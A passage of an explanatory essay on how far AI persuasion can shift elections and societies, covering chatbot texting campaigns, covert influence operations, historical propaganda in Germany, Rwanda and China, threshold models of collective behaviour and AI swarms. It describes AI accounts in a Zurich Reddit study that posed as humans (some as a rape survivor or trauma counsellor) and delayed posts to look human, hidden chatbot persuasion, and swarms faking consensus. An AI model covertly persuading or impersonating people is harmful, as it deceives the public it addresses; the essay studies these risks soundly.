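In April, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Very few voters replied. The table compares these results with those of another texting company, Vector Political, and with the figures Tadepalli quotes from a campaign's account to CBS News.

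| Who gave the figures | Share who replied | How long they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | About 0.9% | Not given |
| Vector Political | 5% to 10% | 10% to 20% of repliers exchanged at least 10 texts |
| Campaign quoted by CBS News | 1.7% | 10% to 20% of repliers stayed for an hour or more |

Vector Political's reply rate seems high compared with its other figures. The company told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The reply rate could still be right if the company sent each person several texts, or if it doesn't count every reply as a conversation. An hour of texting can also involve few messages, since somebody who answers every ten minutes will send only about six.

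For every 100,000 voters texted, the campaign in the last row would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. In the 2024 American experiment, chatbots shifted stated vote choice by about 2 percentage points. If the long conversations had the same effect, the campaign would gain three to seven votes. If all 1,700 people who replied were as easy to persuade as opposition voters in Canada and Poland, where the shift was about 10 points, it would gain 170 votes.

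These are estimates of the texts' possible effect, since the companies count replies rather than changed votes. Their customers mostly prefer not to disclose that they use AI, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The low reply rates may also be due more to texting than to AI. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI was "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate".

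### Covert operations

Covert influence operations hide who is behind a message, typically by posting from false accounts. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Investigators use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI.

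| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims uncritically |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat its claims |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

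OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, described five operations, none of which scored above 2. Operators could use AI to produce as many posts as they wanted, but they still struggled to attract an audience. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Those ratings are weak evidence about what is possible now, because they predate the models that out-argued champion debaters. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches on its own service, and a careful operator could run a downloadable model instead. The scale measures how far public messages spread, not how many people they persuade, so an operation that held thousands of effective private conversations could score low.

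An operation may also try to keep the other side's supporters from voting instead of converting them. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that social media research has focused on average effects, so it can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets. A message that keeps 2% of one group from voting will barely change average turnout across the electorate, but it could affect the result in a swing district where that group is large.

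### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a controlled test of covert AI persuasion. They used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

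*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary that the researchers wrote while the test was still running, explains the method. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best by comparing them in pairs. An account then posted the winner, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes so that it looked human. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions of the AI:

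| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that had guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The first version had a higher success rate than 99% of regular users and 98% of the forum's most successful ones. Guessing personal traits made almost no difference, as in the larger experiments on personalisation. The summary also reports that no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments.

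The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between AI versions. The researchers randomly assigned the AI versions but not the human replies, many of which may have been hasty. They also filtered out posts that needed knowledge of recent events, and discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts were later deleted. The AI earned about 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts.

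A delta shows that a reply made someone reconsider, but the person may not have changed sides, and the researchers did not measure whether the change lasted. People on this forum had also asked strangers to argue with them, so they were about as receptive an audience as a persuader could find outside a paid experiment.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment before it was posted. But the people in these arguments never agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Users were furious when the moderators revealed the study in April 2025, particularly because some accounts had falsely claimed to be people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish the results.

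### Whether superhuman persuasion should be visible by now

Tadepalli uses most of this evidence to argue that the effects found in experiments are missing from the real world. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use AI that is more persuasive than expert humans. If it worked as well outside experiments, elections should swing late towards whoever used it most, and polls should miss part of that swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli concludes that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention and don't hold their views strongly.

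Linch (2026) reached a similar but more tentative conclusion a month earlier in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but adds that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive AI is.

The argument works well against large effects. If AI had given Republicans a late 10-point boost that the polls missed, the actual result would imply that other polling errors had overstated their support by 14 points, which is hard to believe.

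Small effects can't be found by comparing polls with results. Suppose a campaign texts a million people in a state where three million vote, 1.7% reply, and 10% of those switch sides. Those 1,700 votes would change the margin by about 0.1 percentage points, and a four-point polling error is about 35 times as large.

Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as reaching too few supporters of one party or misjudging who will turn out. And people whom AI had won over in September would tell pollsters their new choice in October, so the polling error can only be used to test for persuasion that happened after the last polls.

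Most of the money went on advertisements. Given Kalla and Broockman's results, we would expect these to have little effect whether people or AI made them, so we can't infer from their failure what AI conversations could do. The text campaigns are a better test, but so few people replied that the campaigns mostly confirm how hard it is to start a conversation.

Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero effect, because an opposing campaign couldn't have known which voters were in the comparison group and aimed its reply only at the others. Cancellation is a more plausible explanation for Tadepalli's evidence, which comes from overall results. It is still unconvincing for the AI advertisements, since one party paid for nearly all of them, but both sides used AI to text voters, so the effects of those texts could have cancelled out.

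The last objection is that successful covert campaigns go unnoticed. The Reddit test gives this some support, because its AI accounts argued with people for four months without arousing suspicion and were discovered only because the researchers disclosed them. However, an operation can hide its accounts more easily than its results. If it changed the views of millions of people, pollsters would detect the shift even if nobody could explain it. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep looking for small effects, but it isn't evidence of large ones.

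### Judging a claim that AI swung an election

Suppose a candidate for a state senate wins by 2,000 votes after a chatbot texts 100,000 voters. The company behind the chatbot claims credit, citing the fact that 70% of the people who replied voted for its client. That figure doesn't show that the texts changed any votes, because supporters were probably more likely to reply, as with the tram texts.

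The company could support its claim only if it had sent no texts to a random group of voters, say 20,000. Researchers could then survey everyone in both groups, or compare official vote counts if the company had randomly chosen whole precincts. American voter rolls record who voted, but not for whom, so an effect on turnout is easier to check than an effect on whom people voted for.

Even without a comparison group, the chatbot's reach and the margin of victory can show whether the claim is possible. If 1.7% of the 100,000 people replied, the chatbot talked to 1,700. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 1,001 of those 1,700, or 59%, would have had to switch to change the outcome. Even in Canada and Poland, only about 10% switched.

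If the candidate had won by 100 votes, 51 people switching their votes would have been enough to decide the election. That is 3% of those who replied, and the chatbot could well have persuaded that many. But a local newspaper's endorsement or heavy rain in one town could also have decided a race that close, and we would need the comparison group to know whether the chatbot made the difference.

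## What changes when one actor controls what people hear

In almost all the evidence so far, people could also hear the other side. Americans who texted with a campaign's chatbot also saw the opponent's advertisements, and participants in experiments went back to their usual news and friends. A ruler who controls the radio, the schools or the main chatbots can prevent people from hearing the other side. That possibility is the strongest case for the claim that persuasion could control a society.

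Such monopolies are hard to study because a government that controls the news usually controls it everywhere, which leaves no comparison group. Economists have partly got around this by studying places where some people could receive a radio station and others could not, for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Hills as a natural experiment

Suppose two similar villages are 20 miles from the same transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. Terrain, rather than politics, determines which village can receive the station. If villages with reception behave differently, on average, from similar villages without it, the broadcasts are the likely cause.

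Broadcasters build transmitters near the audiences they most want, so researchers comparing places with good and bad reception adjust for each place's distance from the transmitter and its altitude. The result is the effect of being able to receive the station, averaged over people who listened and people who didn't, much like an intention-to-treat effect.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with different radio reception before and after control of the radio changed hands. Under the democratic Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news that favoured its own side, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the radio turned pro-Nazi before the last competitive election that March, and access to it then helped the Nazis.

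The reversal is useful evidence that the broadcasts influenced votes. If areas with radio had simply been less inclined to vote Nazi, they should have stayed that way when the broadcasts changed. The Nazis also used arrests and violence in the 1933 campaign, but these would explain the reversal only if the Nazis had concentrated them in areas with good reception.

Once the Nazis had a monopoly, the effect of their broadcasts depended on what listeners already thought. The German study, as summarised in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), found that in areas with a long history of anti-Semitism, radio propaganda led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. It had the opposite effect in areas where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

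So even a monopoly broadcaster could not push everyone in the same direction. But a dictatorship needs only a few people in each town who are willing to inform on their neighbours to frighten everybody else, and the broadcasts produced more informers where people were already prejudiced.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists in the Rwandan government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with Hutus who opposed them. Hardliners had founded the radio station RTLM the year before. It won a large audience with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows, and during the genocide its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

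*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses differences in radio reception created by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. The study covers 1,065 villages and compares those in the same district with similar altitudes and distances from a transmitter. It measures participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

Full reception raised that number by 62 to 69%. If 100 people would have taken part in a village without the station, about 165 took part in a similar village with full reception, so the broadcasts would account for roughly 39% of the participants there. But few villages had anything like full reception. Danning notes that the signal covered an average of 19% of a village's area, and that only 104 of the 1,065 villages could receive it over at least half of theirs. For the whole country, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes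 about 10% of participation to the station:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Organised, mostly by militias | 77,000 | 22,000 (29%) |
| By individual civilians | 433,000 | 28,000 (6.5%) |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 (10%) |

The figures are rounded, so the two rows don't add up exactly to the total. Of the 22,000 militia members, about 16,000 joined because people in nearby villages could hear the station, and only 6,000 because people in their own village could. The broadcasts seem to have won over some local leaders, who then recruited others.

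Two checks make the result more convincing. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so the content mattered, not just the radio signal. A separate household survey found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, particularly sons. This fits the genocide, in which the killers disproportionately targeted males, and doesn't depend on whom the courts chose to prosecute.

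Besides persuading, the broadcasts offered an inducement by telling listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. They also spread the message "kill or be killed", and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who resisted. A listener did not have to hate anyone to conclude that taking part was safer than refusing. The 10% is therefore an estimate of what radio added to a campaign of violence already under way, and we can't infer from it what words alone would have done.

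RTLM wasn't the only source of news in Rwanda either. The country had at least 30 independent newspapers that didn't side with the government parties, though many people in the countryside couldn't read them. The station's effect was about half as strong in districts where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher, and the pattern for literacy was similar. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had other sources to check against. That is plausible, but schooling wasn't randomly assigned, so districts with more educated people may have differed in other ways. The analysis does allow for differences in wealth, the most obvious possibility.

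### How much the radio mattered

The political scientist Scott Straus has long disputed the popular image of a "radio machete" that turned ordinary Rwandans into killers. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that the radio station RTLM probably didn't reach the whole country, although the genocide was national. Violence began early in some of the most mountainous areas, where FM reception is worst, and late in some areas near the capital. The most inflammatory broadcasts for which transcripts survive date mainly from mid-May onwards, after most of the killing.

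Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part in the attacks, about 85% of those who answered said no. None named radio as their most important reason. They most often said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

These findings conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's than they appear to. If radio caused 10% of participation, most perpetrators would truthfully say that it had not led them to kill. A man recruited by a militia from the next village would say the same, even if the militia's leader had joined because of a broadcast. Straus accepts that radio coordinated leaders, spurred on some of the most violent people and signalled who held power. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) adds that an average effect of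 radio can't disprove Straus's main point, that the messages mattered only because of the violence around them.

Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus disagree about the strength of the station's two transmitters, and the estimate depends on it. Yanagizawa-Drott's reception map uses data from a government agency and assumes a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in Kigali, the capital. Straus cites a radio technician's court testimony that the mountain transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the map shows reception in places that had none.

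Danning raises the different objection that people who can receive a station do not necessarily listen to it. Several similar studies, including the German one, checked reception against evidence of what people listened to, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no figures on RTLM's audience. Danning also found that including radio reception in the statistical model did not help it predict violence in villages that were not used to fit the model.

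That result is a reason for caution but not a refutation. Typical differences in reception in Rwanda changed participation by only about 12%, and a real effect that small can easily fail to improve predictions when violence varies enormously for other reasons. If many people with good reception didn't listen, that would normally make the estimated effect too small, not too large. The radio probably did cause some of the violence, but the 10% figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

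Foreign broadcasts into closed countries have also had uneven effects, so access to a rival source doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they hear. Danning cites one study that linked BBC reception to the level of resistance in Italy late in the Second World War, and another that found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany.

### What Nazi schools left behind

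Most of the opinion change in AI experiments fades within weeks, whereas the effects of a Nazi childhood were still visible half a century later. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans about their attitudes to Jews. One question, which the researchers quote in *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain.

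People who grew up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. Committed anti-Semites, who gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions, were two to three times as common among them as in the general population. They could still have been a small minority, but people born in the 1920s and 1930s also had much more negative views of Jews on average, so the difference wasn't confined to extremists.

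Old age can't easily explain this, because the oldest people in the surveys, who had grown up before Hitler took power, were less anti-Semitic. The increase was largest among those born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which matches the German radio study. The Nazi generation also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children or young adults, which might have affected their attitudes, but wartime hardship alone would not produce that difference between districts.

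Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably the most effective channel, rather than radio or cinema. A school teaches its pupils for thousands of hours, starts before they have firm opinions, and can reward approved answers and punish others. No AI experiment comes close to those conditions. A chatbot that taught children for ten years under a government's instructions might come close, but the eight-week and four-week studies of adults would be a poor guide to its effects.

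### Censorship that people don't try to escape

Present-day China shows that a government can keep most people away from rival messages without making those messages impossible to find. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half the students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

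Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. They became better informed, and their political attitudes and plans for the future changed substantially and lastingly. In the Fox News experiment, by contrast, most viewers went back to their old channel when the payments ended. One possible reason is that Fox viewers already knew what CNN was like, while the students didn't know they wanted foreign news until they read it.

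The participants were students at selective universities, and they told others little of what they had learned. Even so, the experiment suggests that censorship can last partly because people don't particularly want to get round it. An opponent of a monopoly would have to interest people in other sources and also make those sources available.

Besides censoring social media, the Chinese government has long paid people to post on it while pretending to be ordinary citizens. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) studied these posts using a leaked archive of emails from a local propaganda office, and estimated that the government produces about 448 million a year. Most of the posts cheerfully praised China, its revolutionary history or other patriotic symbols. The writers avoided arguing with critics and generally stayed off controversial subjects, although many observers had assumed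 that the posts argued the government's case.

King and colleagues think the government's posts are meant to distract people and change the subject, particularly when a protest might be forming. If so, the government doesn't need the posts to convince anyone. AI could write millions of such posts very cheaply, and experiments that measure how far a message changes opinion would not show whether the posts distracted people.

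### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Governments spend heavily on crude propaganda that their own citizens mock. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed that its purpose is often to show strength. Only a powerful government can make millions of people sit through lessons they find tedious, so citizens who don't believe the lessons may still conclude that the government could crush a protest.

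Huang tested the idea on Chinese university students, who have to take courses in political ideology. Students with more exposure to this teaching were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This was a correlation, and it might have arisen because students who expected to avoid politics paid more attention in class. In later experiments, Huang (2018) found that heavy-handed propaganda could worsen people's opinion of the government and still make them less willing to protest.

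This makes propaganda similar to the fear of punishment that kept Zimbabwean opposition supporters quiet. It also means that propaganda can control people without persuading them, at least if control only requires them to do nothing.

AI weakens some signals of this kind but not others. Slogans no longer prove that their author is powerful if any small group could produce them by the million. Compulsory lessons would impress people just as much if a machine wrote them, because they show that whoever runs them can make people attend.

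### What the owner of a chatbot could do

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The episode showed how quickly someone can change what a chatbot tells all its users. A newspaper owner who wanted the same result would have needed the cooperation of reporters and editors, any of whom could have refused or resigned.

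But the episode is poor evidence about persuasion. The claims were so out of place that users noticed them at once, and nobody measured whether they changed any minds. A careful company would be subtler, so the public would be less likely to hear about it.

The best test of a subtler approach is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which a chatbot's hidden arguments about basic income barely changed opinion. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to persuade people on most other political subjects. Of every 10,000 conversations on the platform, about 180 were about economic problems, 30 about immigration and 4 about abortion. A company could get more chances by slanting its chatbot to the left or right on every subject, but that would also give auditors more chances to catch it.

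Users would also like the chatbot less if it persuaded more forcefully. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages from the stealth group and had the chatbot answer them again under the openly persuasive instruction. An AI model that predicts which answers people prefer scored the original, subtler replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. In a competitive market, that is a reason for restraint, because annoyed users can leave. If there were only one chatbot, or if every permitted chatbot had the same instructions, users would have no less forceful alternative to switch to.

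A monopolist could also leave things out. Someone who asks what happened in the news this week can't easily tell that the answer omits a strike or a corruption scandal. Velez and colleagues tested added arguments but not missing facts, so we can't infer from their small effect how well omission would work. The behavior of the students in Chen and Yang's study suggests that omission could work for a long time, because few people go looking for news they don't know exists.

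Unlike a company, a state can give the same line to chatbots, schools and television, so a person who checks one against another finds that they agree. It can also read what people ask the chatbots. If citizens know that, they might avoid asking about a protest even if the chatbot makes no argument.

### Warnings, labels and opposing arguments

Several things weaken AI persuasion, and a powerful enough monopolist could remove some of them. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. The stealth experiment offers weak evidence in the same direction. Its hidden arguments had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 on those who hadn't, though the difference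 could be due to chance.

A short lesson on AI persuasion can also help. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested one and found that it gave people some protection against a chatbot's political arguments. Such a lesson is cheap enough for any school or newspaper to offer. It is less clear how long the protection lasts once people use a chatbot every day and stop thinking about the warning.

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to reduce its influence much less than warning readers about bias, which gives them a reason to doubt the message. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that telling people an AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive. This fits the explanation that AI persuades by supplying many relevant claims, since a claim about rents is just as relevant if a machine wrote it.

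Opposing arguments may be the most effective protection. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots promote conspiracy theories, a later correction reversed the effect. German radio slowed the Nazis' growth while their opponents ran it. But a correction works only if it reaches people, and an actor who controls what they hear can block it.

| Protection | Company with a popular chatbot | State that controls the media and main chatbots |
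|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of bias | Can avoid arousing it, but can't stop critics from pointing it out | Can silence critics, but many people may distrust the state anyway |
| Lessons about AI persuasion | Can't stop others from giving them | Can keep them out of schools and the news |
| Labels | Can drop them unless the law requires them | Can drop them |
| Opposing arguments | Can leave them out of its own answers only | Can block most of them |
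| Independent audits | Can obstruct them, but auditors can pose as users | Can outlaw them |
| Rival chatbots | Has to compete with them | Can ban them |

A company would therefore need the government's help, or at least its tolerance, to get anything like a monopoly on what people hear. A state could remove almost everything in the table except private distrust. In Rwanda, listeners were suspicious of the official state station but considered the nominally private RTLM a credible source of news. A government that wanted its chatbot to persuade people might likewise do better to hide its control, while one that only wanted to look strong would advertise it.

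## How individual changes add up to collective behaviour

People keep their private doubts even when the state controls the news and the schools. Whether those doubts lead to resistance depends largely on what people expect one another to do. Two societies with the same average opinion can therefore differ greatly in strikes, protests and riots.

### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how individual changes can add up to collective behaviour. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will join in, because the benefits of joining then begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

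Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would be willing to join a lone rioter. Newspapers would report a riot in one case and a single vandal in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

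| Crowd of 100 | Average threshold | Number who riot |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds run from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| One person's threshold is 2 instead of 1 | 49.51 | 1 |
| As in the row above, but the 50 most reluctant people have each lowered their threshold by 10 | 44.51 | 1 |

In the last row, a persuader has made half the crowd much readier to riot, but the number of people who riot is unchanged. Lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would have led everyone to riot.

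The average can be just as misleading in a large population. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, meaning that a typical person joins once a quarter of the population has. The people who would act unprompted bring in others whose thresholds have been met, and this repeats until the number stops growing. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the process stops at about 4% of the population, but if it is 13 points, practically everyone joins.

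This is the best argument that weak persuasion could have dramatic effects. But to produce those effects deliberately, a persuader has to know whose threshold to change. Nobody keeps a record of thresholds, and people may not know their own until they have to decide whether to join in. An AI that had read somebody's messages for years might guess better than a pollster. But in Granovetter's crowd, misjudging one person's threshold by 1 can be enough to make the plan fail.

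Outcomes in real crowds may be less sensitive to small changes than in this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in the threshold model can make the outcome more predictable. In the crowd with only one rioter, anyone else who joins on a whim fills the gap, and the riot spreads to all 100. If each of the other 99 people has a 1% chance of joining on a whim, the riot spreads 63% of the time. An AI that nudged many people at random could fill such gaps without knowing anybody's threshold. However, a crowd that close to rioting might well have rioted without the AI.

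### Regimes that look stable until they fall

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the same kind of reasoning to explain why major revolutions surprise almost everybody. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a view in public that differs from your private one.

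Suppose 80 of the 100 people in a small town want the mayor gone, but each will say so only after five others have. Nobody speaks, so the mayor appears to have everyone's support, and each of the 80 may believe they are almost alone. Then the mayor handles a flood badly, and five people are angry enough to complain in public. The other 75 can now join them within days, although their opinion of the mayor may not have changed.

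In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for doing it. That helps explain why they stop so quickly once it seems safe to speak.

When people hide their real opinion of a government (preference falsification), a persuader might bring that government down without changing anyone's opinion of it, just by convincing people that others share their view. A ruler who seems to control a population may also only have persuaded people to keep quiet. In Young's experiment in Zimbabwe, for example, mild fear made opposition supporters less willing to dissent.

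The theory is much easier to apply after a revolution than before one. A government that people secretly hate can look exactly like one they support, and once it has fallen, people have good reason to say they opposed it all along. A claim that a regime is one push from collapse is therefore very hard to check.

### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority can change what a whole group does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

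Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used one new name instead. In five groups these people made up less than 25% of members, and on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary members adopted the new name in every group. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

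The result matched the researchers' model, in which people choose the name that has worked best in their recent encounters. But Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Participants had little reason to care what a stranger's face was called, and the payments gave them all a reason to follow the majority once it shifted. People defending a religion or a right would probably resist longer.

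Researchers can sometimes predict where a tipping point lies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes laboratory work in which Andreoni and colleagues (2021) did so from measurable features of the group. It also cites modelling by Iacopini and colleagues (2022) in which the size of the minority needed to reach the tipping point depends on how people meet in groups. A persuader would have to measure these features and meeting patterns in a real society, where they keep changing.

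A quarter of a society is also a lot of people. In the city with a million adults, it would be 250,000 people who never waver, far more than the tram chatbot won over. But in an online forum with 40 regular members, adding 14 fake accounts would bring them to just over a quarter of the total, and their operator could keep them from ever changing position.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

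Granovetter's example assumes that people become more willing to act as more others do. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite among Hong Kong students deciding whether to join the march that opponents of Chinese Communist Party rule held every 1 July.

A week before the march, the researchers asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they thought would. The day before, they told a randomly chosen subset how many classmates actually planned to go. Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one and became more likely to march.

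Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. If a march needs a certain number of people to succeed, someone who expects plenty of others can leave it to them. The students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And marching in a small crowd is a better way to show friends how committed you are.

The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched, although a separate test suggested that students were willing to answer sensitive political questions honestly. Canen and Chakraborty (2023) question what such experiments reveal when they ask people for the turnout they consider most likely. A student might think a small march most likely but also see a real chance of an enormous one, and a single best guess would not show that.

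Cantoni and colleagues don't claim that all protests work this way. Hong Kong's march was part of a long-running movement in a place that still protected basic rights of assembly and expression. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, people may well wait until enough others have joined to make it safer. But the experiment shows that a persuader can't assume falsely predicting a large turnout will produce one. A false rumour that half the university would march might have kept some students at home.

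Four of the same researchers, with Leonardo Bursztyn, examined what makes people keep protesting. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021), they gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect financial incentive to attend one march. They also varied how many students received the offer in each group studying the same subject in the same year. The sample was 849 students, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements*.

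The incentive raised attendance at later protests, for which the researchers offered nothing, but only among students who had enough fellow students with the same offer. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that organisers build lasting commitment "through social groups". In Broockman and Kalla's experiment, the Fox News viewers who were paid were scattered individuals rather than groups of friends, which may partly explain why they returned to their old channel.

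The result suggests that an AI chatbot that talks to people one at a time may not prompt lasting action, because it doesn't give them companions. But a campaign that knew who was friends with whom could concentrate on a few circles of friends, and might then get lasting participation from a single payment or conversation.

### Faking a consensus

If people act on what they think others believe, a persuader could try to fake what others appear to believe. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of AI-run accounts could do this on social media. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

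Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they posted similar things at similar times. An AI swarm could put the same idea to gardeners, football fans and parents in each group's own style, so that it seemed to have arisen independently in all three. People reasonably treat agreement between independent sources as evidence. If five strangers say a bridge is closed, you have more reason to turn back than if one does, but that extra reason disappears if one person is behind all five reports.

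Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond. They also acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that AI will overcome the cost and slowness of such operations.

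Researchers have demonstrated some parts of the threat separately. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) counts 34 undisclosed AI accounts and more than 1,500 comments in the University of Zurich's test on Reddit, but those accounts tried to win arguments, not to make an opinion look popular. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that groups of AI agents can reach agreement. One older model could do this only in groups of up to about 30 agents, while another still did it with 1,000, the largest group tested.

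| Step in the claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI accounts can pass as people | Shown on Reddit |
| Large numbers of AI agents can agree among themselves | Shown, with no people involved |
| Several AIs that agree can sway a person more than one can | Shown in small experiments |
| A swarm can mislead a real community about what most people think | Projected |
| The community then acts differently | Projected |

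Some researchers study the last two steps by simulating the public as well as the swarm. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik and Dong (2026) built a simulated platform that records every step of an influence campaign, from planning to its effect on an artificial population. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found, in another simulation, that spreading a message across many sources had no reliable advantage when the amount of exposure was the same. Simulations like these can help in designing detectors, but they can't establish how people would react.

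### What people do when several AIs agree

The direct evidence comes from experiments in which one person talks with a small group of AI agents. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents that all took the same side and used the same arguments. Groups changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, and people felt more pressure to agree with them. Five agents changed opinions no more than three did, and with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position.

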